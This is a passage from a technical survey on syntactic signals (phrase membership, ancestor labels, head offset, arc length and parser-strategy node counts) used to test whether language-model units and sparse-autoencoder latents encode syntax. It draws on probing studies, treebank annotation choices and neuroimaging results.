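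The best test words are those whose part of speech doesn't determine membership. Participles and conjunctions made up half the errors in a sample that Ramshaw and Marcus inspected. For example, "growing" is inside a smallest noun phrase in "the growing company" but outside one in "the company is growing". A unit that tracks membership should respond differently to the word in these two contexts.

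### Ancestor labels, position and length

A yes/no signal does not show which phrases surround the noun phrase. Ancestor labels provide some of this information because they identify the first three phrasal nodes above a word (its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent).

| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | NP | NP | WHNP | VP | NP | NP | VP | S |
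| Grandparent | NP | NP | SBAR | S | VP | VP | S | none |
| Great-grandparent | S | S | NP | SBAR | S | S | none | none |

"Dog" and "cat" have the same parent label, but their grandparent labels differ because "the cat" is the object inside a verb phrase. Three levels of labels still don't determine membership, because the NP that contains "chased" is its fourth ancestor. Merging single-child chains also changes these labels, as it does constituent depth.

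*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) also required its probes to predict "None" for words with no such ancestor. This gives the probes some credit for detecting depth, because a word has no great-grandparent only if its constituent depth is below 3.

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, tested whether recurrent networks encode these labels by training a small classifier with one hidden layer to predict each label from a word's vector. The networks had been trained on dependency parsing, semantic role labelling, translation or language modelling. The baseline predicted each word's most common label. The table gives their accuracies for the language model, which combined a left-to-right network with a right-to-left one. The last column, calculated from those accuracies, is the share of the baseline's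 errors that the language model removed.

| Label | Baseline (%) | Input layer (%) | Best layer (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.1 | 93.6 | 47 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 58 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 52.4 | 78.6 | 53 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 42.5 | 64.2 | 35 |

Knowing the word alone gives 81.9% for parent labels, so the 92.3% result is a gain of only 10.4 points. The grandparent result is better evidence of context because it gains 24 points over the baseline.

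Blevins and colleagues concluded that deeper layers capture higher levels of the tree. Three of their networks fit this conclusion, because the best layer for grandparent labels comes after the best layer for part of speech. The language model doesn't fit it, because all four of its scores peak at layer 2. Classifiers with a hidden layer also reveal little about single units, because they can combine hundreds of values in non-linear ways.

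Two more signals are a word's position within its phrase and the length of that phrase. Within the smallest NPs, "The" and "dog" have positions 1 and 2, as do "the" and "cat", and both phrases have length 2. Within the largest NP, the positions run from 1 to 6 and the length is 6 for every word. Words outside the phrase should have a missing value instead of 0. A unit whose activity rises or falls during a phrase would match position within the span better than membership. But the largest NP here is the subject and begins the sentence, so position within it equals position in the sentence. Distinguishing the two requires phrases that start later.

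### A recurrent network that received the brackets

The most direct older test of membership comes from Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*. They trained language models with a single layer of LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on five versions of the *Wall Street Journal* trees:

- bare brackets without words
- bare brackets with words
- labelled brackets, such as "(VP" and "VP)", without words
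- labelled brackets with words
- the raw text

The network read each bracket as an ordinary token and learned to predict the next token. An LSTM stores information in a context vector $c_t$, which it updates at each token by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. After training, most entries of $f_t$ were close to 0 or 1, and most entries of $u_t$ were close to −1, 0 or 1. An entry of $c_t$ can therefore keep its old value and add or subtract one, just like a counter.

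With bare brackets, Shibata and colleagues found a single entry that correlated with nesting depth at 0.997 without words and 0.998 with them. With labelled brackets, no single entry correlated as strongly with the depth of one phrase type, but a weighted sum of entries correlated with the number of enclosing VPs at 0.983 without words and 0.995 with them.

They then trained a classifier to decide whether the network was inside a VP, with a penalty that pushed it to use few entries. For labelled brackets with words, it reached an accuracy of 0.991 using 51 of the 1,000 entries, compared with around 0.7 by chance. Accuracy was 0.97 with 27 entries and 0.87 with 12. On raw text, the context vector correlated less strongly with VP depth, and they give no accuracy for VP membership.

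The supplied brackets limit what the 0.991 shows, because a program could track whether it is inside a VP by adding one at "(VP" and subtracting one at "VP)", ignoring the words. The training task also rewards this counting, since a sentence can end only when every bracket has closed, and the networks predicted the ends of bracketed sentences almost perfectly. The result does show that a network trained only to predict the next token can hold a value through a phrase of any length once the phrase's start and end are marked, although finding those boundaries in raw text is harder.

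### Which phrases to count

Span-membership signals cover only the phrases that the treebank annotates. Noun phrases in the Penn Treebank are flat inside, so no phrase covers just "old red barn" in "the big old red barn", and a unit that tracked such inner groups would match no signal.

Many theories of grammar analyse "the dog" as a determiner phrase (DP), with "the" as its head and "dog" as an NP inside it. Under this analysis, neither determiner in the running sentence is inside a smallest NP. Words 1 to 6 are all still inside a DP, so a match that seems to fail with one label can succeed with the other.

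In the Penn Treebank, some noun phrases have labels other than NP. Ramshaw and Marcus note that "Bank of England" has the label NAC in "Bank of England governor", and that their rule for finding the smallest noun phrases leaves out "governor". Another label, NX, covers parts of some coordinated noun phrases. A membership signal should therefore come with a list of the labels it counts.

A model might instead group words in a way that has no treebank label. One candidate is the phase, which in phase theory is a set of words that the grammar completes in one stage. In Chen and Chin's questions, the phrase-structure distance between "what" and the embedded subject is the same whether the clause is bare or infinitival, but phase theory predicts a greater separation in the infinitival clause. In 10 of the 13 models, most of the layers with a significant effect agreed with this prediction. The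 other three models showed roughly no effect or a slight reversal. This mixed evidence concerns distances rather than membership, so it gives little reason yet to replace noun phrases with phases in a membership signal.

### Whether a model holds a value through a phrase

Using span membership as a signal also assumes that a model keeps a value constant from the first word of a phrase to the last. The model could just as well mark only the phrase's boundaries and compute which words are inside when needed.

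Probes show that transformers carry information about phrases, but not how they represent it. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), classifiers predicted chunk tags from four pretrained models with up to 95.9% accuracy for a simple tag set and 90.7% for a detailed one. The probes beat their baselines, including an untrained BERT, but a probe can predict a tag by combining many units, even if none of them stays active throughout the phrase.

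There is less evidence about single latents. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* that parts of speech are easy to recover from sparse-autoencoder latents, but from compact groups of latents instead of one latent per category. Phrase membership is more abstract than part of speech, so a dedicated latent for it would be surprising.

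*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) assumes that syntactic latents are active on particular tokens, while semantic latents stay active across many. Phrase membership fits neither group, because it is syntactic but can last for many words. The paper's test of syntax used part-of-speech labels, which describe one word at a time, so it didn't cover this case.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how many consecutive tokens a latent stays active. For the 1,000 most active latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the mean run grew from 1.1 tokens in the earliest layer to 1.8 in later ones. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the mean stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Even a two-token phrase such as "the cat" is longer than the 1.8-token mean, so latents that stay active through whole phrases are probably uncommon, though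 a few could exist without raising the mean much.

In a typical latent, 5 to 11% of runs of active tokens stopped for exactly one token and then resumed. Joining these runs raised the mean run length by 10 to 44%, depending on the layer. It is therefore reasonable to allow one inactive token inside a phrase when testing membership.

A long run of activation isn't by itself evidence that a latent tracks span membership, because a frequently active latent has long runs by chance. If a latent is active on each token independently with probability $f$, its mean run length is $1/(1-f)$ tokens. In the example sentence, 6 of the 8 tokens are inside an NP, and a latent active at that rate would have a mean run of 4 tokens by chance.

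Cagnetta and Acevedo also trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens, each generated from a binary tree, so they knew every phrase. The network began representing the identity of a four-token phrase at its fourth token, when the phrase was complete, and kept representing it through the next three tokens, which belonged to the neighbouring phrase. They report a related finding from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), in which GPT-style models trained on more varied artificial grammars encoded phrases at the boundaries of their spans.

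If language models do the same with English, the code for "The dog" would start at "dog" and last into the relative clause, whereas the membership signal is yes on "The" and "dog". A unit carrying this code would therefore seem to match membership poorly. The artificial trees are much more regular than English, because every phrase at a given level has the same length, but a delayed version of the membership signal is easy to compute and worth scoring alongside the ordinary one.

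A latent can also switch off while the model retains some of the signal. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a latent had been active, the model's later activations stayed aligned for a while with the direction the latent contributes to them. A standard autoencoder, though, handles every token separately. Scoring this alignment as well as the latent would catch span membership that the autoencoder's output misses.

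This persistence faded more slowly in natural documents than in texts that Luo and colleagues assembled from unrelated sentences. Phrases were intact in both, so the difference comes from context beyond the sentence, such as topic. The signal would be evidence for membership only if it stayed high through long phrases and dropped where they end. In the running sentence, it would have to stay high through "cat" and drop at "slept".

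## Head distance: how far away and in which direction the head lies

Span membership shows which phrases surround a word, but not which other word it attaches to. Head offset turns that link into a number. If $h_i$ is the position of word $i$'s head, the head offset $o_i$ and the arc length $\ell_i$ are

$$o_i = h_i - i, \qquad \ell_i = |o_i|.$$

A positive offset means that the head comes later in the sentence, and a negative one means that it came earlier.

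| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | dog | slept | chased | dog | cat | chased | none | slept |
| Head offset | +1 | +5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 | none | −1 |
| Arc length | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | none | 1 |

The arc lengths add up to 13. "Dog" alone contributes 5, because the whole relative clause stands between it and its verb.

### The root and punctuation

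The root has no head, so its offset needs a separate rule. UD files record the root's head as 0, and a program that subtracts positions without checking for the root gives "slept" an offset of 0 − 7 = −7. That would be the longest arc in the sentence, but its length would only reflect the word's position.

Setting the root's head distance to zero places the root nearer to its head than any other word, and on the signed scale it puts the root between words whose head is just to the left and words whose head is just to the right. The root is usually the main verb, so a unit that only detects main verbs appears to track distance. A hypothetical unit active only on the root "slept" correlates with arc length at −0.44 if the root gets 0, and at +0.80 if the root gets 7 by mistake. It is best to leave the root's distance missing and test whether a word is the root as a separate yes/no signal.

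Punctuation also distorts the values. UD attaches a final full stop to the main verb, so the full stop's arc length measures how far the main verb is from the end of the sentence. With the full stop, the arc lengths in "The dog that chased the cat slept" and "The dog chased the cat that slept" both add up to 13. Without it, the totals are 12 and 8. These better reflect the difference between the sentences, since only the first has a subject far from its verb.

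Commas also change the offset, because they take up positions between words. In "The dog, old and tired, slept", the offset of "dog" is +6 if the commas count as positions and +4 if they don't. The model processes a token for each comma, so counting them is reasonable if the hypothesis is about distance in the model's input. If it's about distance in words, it's better to renumber the words without the commas.

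### Sign and scale

The sign of the head distance indicates whether a word's head comes later or earlier in the sentence. English determiners, adjectives and subjects usually come before their heads, while objects and relative clauses come after. Ignoring the sign therefore groups words with quite different roles.

Evidence suggests that models represent which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning's distance probe recovers only the links, but Diego-Simón and colleagues' polar probe recovered 70.2% of arcs with the correct head and relation from BERT-large, 62.9% from Llama-2-7B and 60.6% from Mistral-7B. Once the head is known, word order determines the sign of the head distance.

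Correlation with signed offset is a demanding test because it assumes that the activation rises steadily from words with a distant head on the left to words with a distant head on the right. A unit might instead track only the direction or only the length, so the yes/no signal "the head is to the right" and the arc length are worth scoring separately.

Arc lengths are also very skewed. Over the seven words of the running sentence that have a head, offset and arc length correlate at 0.63, but without "dog", which has a long arc, they correlate at −0.86. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of "dog", which accounts for 77% of the variance in arc length here and 62% of the variance in log arc length.

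The logarithm of 1 is 0, so multiplying the log distance by the sign would erase the direction of every adjacent head. A signed version can use $\text{sign}(o_i)\ln(1+|o_i|)$ instead, which gives +0.69 for "The", +1.79 for "dog" and −1.10 for "chased".

### The farthest dependent

Distance can also be measured from a word to its farthest dependent instead of to its head. In the example sentence, this gives +2 for "dog" (to "chased"), +2 for "chased" (to "cat"), −1 for "cat" and −5 for "slept". The root now has a value, but the four words without dependents don't.

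Head offset describes a word's own attachment, while the farthest dependent describes the stretch of text over which a head has to combine with other words, so they suit different hypotheses. For example, a unit that is highly active on "slept" because a long subject has just ended would match the farthest-dependent measure but not head offset, which has no value for "slept".

### Who counts as the head

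Head distance depends on the annotation scheme more than the other signals do, because choosing a different head can change both its size and its sign. The table compares UD, SUD (a UD variant with function words as heads) and the Stanford conversion, a set of rules from 2006 for turning Penn Treebank trees into dependency trees.

| Phrase | Words with values | UD | SUD | Older Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
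| slept in the park | in, the, park | +2, +1, −3 | −1, +1, −2 | −1, +1, −2 |
| The dog may have slept | The, dog, may, have, slept | +1, +3, +2, +1, root | +1, +1, root, −1, −1 | +1, +3, +2, +1, root |
| dogs and small cats | and, small, cats | +2, +1, −3 | +2, +1, −3 | −1, +1, −3 |

In the first phrase, UD makes the noun the head of the preposition, and the arc lengths add up to 6. If the preposition is the head, they add up to 4. In the second phrase, UD makes "slept" the head of both auxiliaries and the subject, and the total is 7. SUD links each verb to the one before it and the subject to "may", which reduces the total to 4. The root also moves from the last word to the third.

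The older Stanford conversion makes prepositions heads, as SUD does, but attaches auxiliaries to the main verb, as UD does. It also attaches a conjunction to the first member of the list, whereas UD attaches it to the member that follows. The Prague Dependency Treebank, a large Czech collection, makes the conjunction the head of the words it joins.

The rule for attaching conjunctions has a large effect on the length of their arcs. Vigneaux and colleagues used the older Stanford conversion, and in their data about a tenth of the arcs between a conjunction and its head span 11 words or more. Under UD, most of those conjunctions would have a head only a few words away. A unit that responds to "and" would therefore look like a detector of long arcs under the Stanford conversion and of short arcs under UD.

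UD and the Stanford schemes agree much better on a verb's main arguments. Chen and Chin point out that spaCy's Stanford-style scheme draws the same arcs as UD for subjects, direct objects and clausal complements. If a unit's score changes a lot between UD and a Stanford-style scheme, function words are the first thing to check.

### Arcs that cross a gap

A related signal is the number of arcs that cross the gap between two neighbouring words. An arc crosses gap $i$ if one end is at word $i$ or earlier and the other is at word $i+1$ or later.

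| | The / dog | dog / that | that / chased | chased / the | the / cat | cat / slept | slept / . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs that cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Words on the left with such an arc | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first row adds up to 13, the same as the arc lengths, because an arc of length 5 crosses five gaps. The count also works as a running total, like the bracket counter for constituent depth. If $r_i$ arcs link word $i$ to later words and $l_i$ link it to earlier ones, then

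$$g_i = g_{i-1} + r_i - l_i,$$

starting from $g_0 = 0$. At "chased", one arc begins (to "cat") and two end (from "that" and "dog"), so the count drops from 3 to 2.

The count is the number of links whose second word has not yet appeared. After "that", three links are pending: "dog" with "slept", "dog" with "chased", and "that" with "chased". At "cat", only the link between "dog" and "slept" is still pending. In their study of sentence ends, He and colleagues used a measure of this kind, the number of unresolved dependencies.

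The second row of the table counts words instead of arcs, assuming that a system holds each word only once, however many links it has. The two rows differ after "dog", where one word has two links pending. Yngve's depth is a third measure of what remains unfinished. It differs most at the start, where "The" has a value of 4 but only one arc crosses the gap after it.

Changing the order of the same words can change the number of pending links. Without the full stop, the counts between adjacent words are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 1 for "The dog that chased the cat slept", and 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 for "The dog chased the cat that slept". A unit that tracks pending links should be more active in the middle of the first sentence than in the middle of the second.

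### How long arcs usually are

Most arcs are short. *The Cross-linguistic Variations in Dependency Distance Minimization and its Potential Explanations* (Niu, Wang and Liu, 2023) summarises earlier counts in which around half of all arcs join neighbouring words and arcs longer than 7 are rare. A rule that always guesses a neighbouring head would thus get the arc length right about half the time.

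Researchers have disagreed about the shape of the distribution of arc lengths. In an exponential distribution, each extra word of length multiplies the frequency by the same factor. In a power law, the proportional drop gets smaller as arcs get longer. With an exponent of 2, for example, arcs of length 2 are a quarter as common as arcs of length 1, but arcs of length 11 are still 83% as common as arcs of length 10. In *CLIQS*, Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson reported an apparent power law in all 34 languages they examined.

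*The distribution of syntactic dependency distances* (2022) combines the two accounts. It fits either an exponential or a power law to short arcs, depending on the language, and a separate exponential to long ones. For English, both curves are exponential, whether the trees follow UD or SUD. Very long arcs are therefore rare, so a test that depends on them needs a lot of text.

Arcs are also shorter than they would be by chance. Liu (2008) showed this for 20 languages in *Dependency distance as a metric of language comprehension difficulty* by comparing real sentences with randomly ordered trees of the same length. In *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages*, Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015) kept each sentence's tree and changed only its word order. Working down from the root, they put each head and its dependents in random order. They did this 100 times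 per sentence.

Real sentences had shorter total arc lengths than the random versions in all 37 languages. In 12-word English sentences, the total averaged 20.7, against 28.4 for the random orders, or about 1.9 words per arc instead of 2.6. The result also held when each relation had a fixed place relative to the head, as subjects usually do in English. In that comparison, the difference wasn't statistically significant for Telugu, which had a small corpus of short sentences. Futrell and colleagues treated prepositions as heads in their main analysis and found the same pattern when they used content words as heads instead.

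*Liberating language research from dogmas of the 20th century* (2015) objects that these baselines already contain part of the effect. The random procedure keeps each head and everything below it in one unbroken stretch, a property of language that may result from a preference for short arcs. The objection seems right, but it suggests that the study underestimated the preference. If $n$ words are ordered at random without this constraint, the expected length of an arc is $(n+1)/3$, so the total for 12 words would be about 48.

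In *Response to Liu, Xu, and Liang (2015) and Ferrer-i-Cancho and Gómez-Rodríguez (2015)*, Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015) acknowledged that they should have credited Liu. They defended their baselines as a way to isolate preferences about word order. Liu's comparison, by contrast, can't separate word order from other ways to shorten arcs, such as splitting an idea into two sentences or dropping a pronoun.

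The usual explanation is that long arcs are harder to produce and understand, because a speaker or listener has to retrieve a word from further back. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) also describes experiments in which people who learned a small invented language rearranged it to make its arcs shorter. But the effect is much weaker in Japanese, Korean and Turkish, which tend to put heads last, than in Italian, Indonesian or Irish. Head-final languages will differ from English in both typical arc length and the balance of positive and negative offsets, so a unit's score in one language is weak evidence of its score in another.

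### One head, and distance apart from relation

Head offset assumes that each word has a single head, but many words arguably have more. In "Dogs bark and chase cats", "dogs" is the subject of both verbs, but the basic UD tree links it only to "bark". In the running sentence, "dog" is also the understood subject of "chased", so a unit that linked the two would track an offset of +2, while the signal has +5. UD's optional "enhanced" layer adds some of these links, but then a word can have several offsets, and one has to decide whether to use the nearest, the farthest or all of them.

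The signal also assumes that distance matters apart from the type of relation. This is harder to defend, because some relations are nearly always short and others often long. For each relation in the Penn Treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues calculated the length that 90% of its arcs do not exceed:

| Dependent and its head | Length that covers 90% of arcs |
|---|---|
| Possessive "'s" and its noun | 1 |
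| Adjective and noun | 2 |
| Auxiliary and main verb | 2 |
| Determiner and noun | 3 |
| Direct object and verb | 4 |
| Subject and verb | 7 |
| Verb of a relative clause and the noun it describes | 9 |
| Second member of a list and the first | 13 |
| Verb of an adverbial clause and the main verb | 17 |

Verbs of reported statements ("left" in "She said he left") also have a value of 17. Relations with a value of 4 or less make up 59% of arcs in the treebank's training set, and the three relations with a value of 17 make up 3%.

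A unit that detects determiners will therefore correlate negatively with arc length, and a unit that detects the verbs of adverbial clauses will correlate positively, though neither measures distance. The useful variation is among words that have the same relation to their heads. "Dog" and "that" are both subjects in the running sentence, with arc lengths of 5 and 1. "The" has an arc length of 4 in "the big old red barn" and 1 in "the barn". If a unit's activation doesn't change between cases like these, arc length is probably a proxy for something else.

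### How well probes recover long arcs

There is much more evidence about whether probes recover long arcs than about whether any unit represents their length. The most detailed study is by Vigneaux and colleagues (August 2026), who tested five models: BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B. They trained Hewitt and Manning-style distance probes at many points in each network, built a tree from each probe's distances by linking words that were close together, and counted how many of the treebank's arcs the tree contained. The best probe for each model recovered between 76.2% (ModernBERT) and 81.5% (BERT) of all arcs, ignoring direction.

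These averages combine very different results for different relations. The probes did best on relations with a small set of words in a fixed order, such as the parts of "as well as" or the auxiliary of a passive verb. They did worst on adverbial clauses and on pairs of clauses joined without a conjunction. Frequency doesn't explain this, because the treebank has almost as many adverbial clauses as passive auxiliaries.

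Arc length explains more of it. In all five models, the average recovery rate fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then stayed nearly flat. The 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues had found a decline with distance for all relations together, so Vigneaux and colleagues asked whether it had the same form in each relation. For relation $k$ at distance $\delta$, they fitted

$$\text{recovery}_k(\delta) = a_k + b_k \ln \delta,$$

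separately at each point in the network. With a negative $b_k$, going from 1 word to 2 costs as much as going from 8 to 16.

The fit was nearly perfect for negation, auxiliaries and forms of "be" before a predicate, but poor for conjunctions, reported statements and reduced relatives such as "chased by the dog". Across all relations and layers, the median share of variance that the formula explained ranged from 0.59 in DeBERTa to 0.78 in BERT. Some of the good fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because relations with short arcs have few distances to fit, with only three for passive auxiliaries.

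Reported statements are the most informative exception. Their arcs vary the most in length, yet the probe recovered long ones about as often as short ones, so distance alone doesn't make an arc hard to recover. The formula fits badly because recovery barely declines with length, not because the results are scattered.

This also makes the average curve harder to interpret. At long distances, only a few long-range relations still have enough arcs to count. This change in the mix of relations may explain part of the flat stretch, so a curve for each relation is better evidence than the average.

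Vigneaux and colleagues then predicted the recovery rate of each of the 42 relations from three properties: the mean logarithm of its arc lengths, the spread of those logarithms, and the variety of its heads, with similar words counted as partly the same. Together these explained between 61% and 75% of the variance in recovery rate across relations, depending on the model.

In BERT, doubling a relation's typical arc length lowered the predicted recovery rate by about 17 percentage points, with the other two properties held constant. More varied heads also lowered the rate, while more spread in arc length raised it, probably because, for the same mean, a relation with a few very long arcs has mostly shorter ones. The variety of the dependents made no similar difference. Replacing the mean logarithm with the logarithm of the mean length reduced the explained variance by about 9 points in every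 model, which supports taking the logarithm of each word's head distance for the signal.

To check that the pattern wasn't an artefact of the treebank, they repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its probes showed almost no decline with distance. This control is weaker than it seems, because even the best of those probes recovered only 9.3% of arcs, so accuracy was too low to fall much with distance.

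## Which values depend on words still to come

In the running sentence, the head offset of "dog" is +5 because its head, "slept", comes five words later. A left-to-right model has not processed any of those five words when it reaches "dog". Given the same preceding text, its activation at "dog" is therefore the same as in "The dog slept", where the correct offset is +1.

Opens has the same problem at "The", which begins three constituents in the running sentence but only two in "The dog slept". The extra one is the outer noun phrase that holds the relative clause. Whoever drew the tree had read the whole sentence, so they started that phrase at "The", two words before the first evidence for it, "that".

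### When each value becomes certain

The table gives the word at which each value becomes certain. A dash means that it is certain at the word itself.

| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | that | – | – | – | slept | – | – | – |
| Closes | – | that | – | the | – | slept | full stop | – |
| Constituent depth | that | that | – | – | slept | slept | – | – |
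| Head offset | that | slept | chased | – | slept | slept | none | – |
| Inside any NP | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The value for `opens` at "the" (5) can't be determined until "slept" appears. If the sentence had continued "the cat in the hat", an outer noun phrase would also have opened at "the".

The value of Closes depends on later words at four points in the sentence. "Dog" might have been part of "dog food", in which case no phrase would end there. "Chased" might have ended its clause, and "slept" might have continued as "slept soundly". The five closings at "cat" become certain only at "slept", because if "up the tree" had come next, only "the cat" would have ended at "cat".

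For head offset, what matters most is whether the head comes before or after the word. Four words ("The", "dog", "that" and "the") have their heads to the right, so their offsets can't be known when the model reads them. The other three tokens ("chased", "cat" and the full stop) have heads that the model has already read. Later words can still change the head, though, since in "chased the cat food" the head of "cat" would be "food".

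Each of the eight words can be identified as inside or outside a noun phrase as soon as it appears, partly because the sentence happens to include "that", which marks the start of the relative clause. In "The dog chased by the cat slept", which has no such marker, a reader who has only reached "chased" can't tell whether it is the main verb or part of the subject.

The table leaves out far-fetched readings and coordination. If the sentence continued "and the bird sang", the Penn Treebank would put another S above the first clause, and the constituent depth of every word in that clause would rise by one. So strictly speaking, no word's constituent depth is certain until the sentence ends.

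Span membership and leftward head offsets mostly test whether a model keeps a record of what it has read. The opens signal comes close to testing the same thing, because so many English phrases begin with a function word. For closes, the model must predict something about the next word, and for a rightward offset, it must predict how many words will come before the head. Yngve's depth requires prediction by definition, since it counts the parts of the sentence still to come.

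Constituent depth depends partly on earlier words and partly on words still to come. Dependency depth can be easier to predict than the arc it comes from. For example, "dog" has depth 1 if it is the subject of the main verb, whatever that verb is and however late it comes.

### A ceiling on the score

These predictions put a limit on how well any unit in a left-to-right model can score. Let $f_i$ be the signal's value at word $i$, and let $e_i$ be its average over all the ways the text could continue, given the words up to $i$. The remainder, $f_i - e_i$, is uncorrelated with anything that a model can compute from those words. For any activation $a$, therefore,

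$$|r(a, f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}}.$$

If the words so far account for 64% of a signal's variance, the highest possible correlation is 0.8, so a unit that scores 0.6 has reached three quarters of the maximum. Comparing its raw score with another unit's 0.7 on a signal that the words so far fully determine, such as leftward offset, would understate how well the first unit tracks its signal.

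When a signal depends heavily on later words, a low score is therefore weak evidence that a unit doesn't track syntax. A high score is more interesting than usual, because it means the unit carries information about structure still to come. This is quite possible, since these models are trained to predict the next token, and predicting a verb after "The dog that chased the cat" amounts to predicting that the subject has ended.

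### Counts tied to parsing strategies

Listeners also hear a sentence one word at a time, so researchers who compare parse trees with brain activity must decide at which word to count each node. They usually follow a parsing strategy, a rule for when a program reading from left to right adds each node to the tree.

A top-down parser adds a node when the node's first word arrives, so its count at each word equals the number of constituents that open there. A bottom-up parser adds a node when the node's last word arrives, so its count equals the number that close there. Lopopolo and colleagues counted phrases bottom-up. A left-corner parser adds a node as soon as the node's first child is complete.

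| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom-up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Left-corner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The left-corner count at "dog" is 1 because "dog" completes "The dog", the first child of the full subject. The count at "cat" is 2 because "cat" completes both the full subject, which is the first child of the top S, and the verb phrase, which is the only child of the inner S. Merging the inner S with its verb phrase would reduce the count at "cat" to 1.

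Each row adds up to 9, because every strategy counts each of the nine nodes once. If a unit matches one row better than another, the difference can only come from when each strategy counts the nodes.

Stanojević, Brennan and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling structure-building in the brain with CCG parsing and large language models*, rank the strategies by how speculative they are about unseen words. Top-down parsing is the most speculative and already has the outer noun phrase in place at "The". Left-corner parsing adds that phrase at "dog", still one word before there is evidence for it. Bottom-up parsing builds nodes only over words already read.

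But bottom-up counts still require prediction, because the parser has to determine whether a phrase has ended. In Stanojević and colleagues' example, "Mary reads papers daily", a bottom-up parser can build a complete sentence at "papers" and then have to restructure the verb phrase to add "daily". Counts from a finished tree leave out this revision, because the tree already places the end of the verb phrase at "daily".

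In the running sentence, four bottom-up counts depend on a later word, compared with three left-corner counts (at "dog", "chased" and "cat") and two top-down counts. Bottom-up is the least speculative strategy but has the most such values, because usually the only sign that an English phrase has ended is that something else begins.

### What the counts predict in people

*Neurophysiological dynamics of phrase-structure building during sentence processing* (Nelson, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from 721 electrodes in the left hemispheres of 12 people with epilepsy. They read sentences of 3 to 10 words in English or French, one word at a time, and scrambled lists of the same words for comparison. In many language areas, activity rose with each word of a sentence and fell when words could merge into a phrase.

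Their main measure was the number of open nodes, which are words and finished phrases not yet joined into a larger unit. For the running sentence, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2 and 3. At "cat", the five open nodes are "The dog", "that", "chased", "the" and "cat". At "slept", the whole subject has become one node, so only two are open.

This measure suits a left-to-right model well because the count at a word includes only the merges up to the previous word. All eight values are therefore certain when their words arrive. For example, the subject has clearly ended by the time a reader reaches "slept".

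Nelson and colleagues found that bottom-up and left-corner counts fitted the recordings better than top-down counts in most of these areas. They also saw activity fall after words that could have ended a phrase but didn't have to, such as "students" in "ten sad students of Bill Gates". Closes is 0 at "students" if the tree has no smaller phrase ending there. A language model unit that behaved like the patients' brains would therefore seem to give false alarms, and it would be fairer to compare it with the number of phrases that could end at each word.

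The results for speaking look different. Giglio, Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening*, analysed brain scans of 16 people who retold a television episode and 36 others who listened to one of the retellings. In speakers, activity in three language areas rose with top-down counts. In listeners, it rose with bottom-up counts, most clearly in the left posterior temporal area. The speakers and listeners were different people, so some of the contrast could come from differences between the groups.

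Speakers know roughly what they will say next, so early counting is plausible. Moving the top-down counts one word earlier further improved the fit to the speakers' scans. The same shift is worth trying on a language model, because the activation at each token has to support a prediction of the next. A model reading a treebank is otherwise like a listener, since someone else chose the words, but it might be closer to a speaker when it generates its own text.

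Giglio and colleagues' open nodes measure differs from Nelson and colleagues' measure of the same name. It counts the nodes that a top-down parser has opened and a bottom-up parser has not yet closed. For the running sentence, the counts after the closings at each word are 3, 2, 3, 5, 6, 1, 1 and 0. These are the shared depth values with a final 0 added. The count at "The" already includes the outer noun phrase, so this measure depends on later words, unlike the count of waiting items.

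In *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for top-down counts in listeners too. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, to record 24 people listening to 49 minutes of Dutch fairy tales. The analysis controlled for the sound of the speech and each word's frequency and predictability. All three counts explained some activity that the other two did not, but top-down counts explained the most. When the analysis also controlled for pauses, pitch and other cues to spoken boundaries, the contributions of bottom-up and left-corner counts shrank, while the top-down contribution stayed fairly stable.

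Several things could explain why the studies disagree. Dutch often puts the verb after its object, so a left-corner parser can't add the verb phrase until the object ends, which Coopmans and colleagues consider unrealistically late. They and Giglio and colleagues both suggest that people predict more when listening to a polished story than to spontaneous speech full of corrections. Nelson and colleagues used isolated sentences, which gave readers little context for prediction. Nobody has varied these factors within one experiment, so the human results give no good reason to choose one count in advance for a language model.

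The counts also don't show that a brain runs the matching parser. Coopmans and colleagues describe them as stand-ins for early or late structure building. Both they and Giglio and colleagues assume what they call a perfect oracle, a parser that always picks the analysis that later turns out to be right. Any left-to-right model will sometimes fail to do this.

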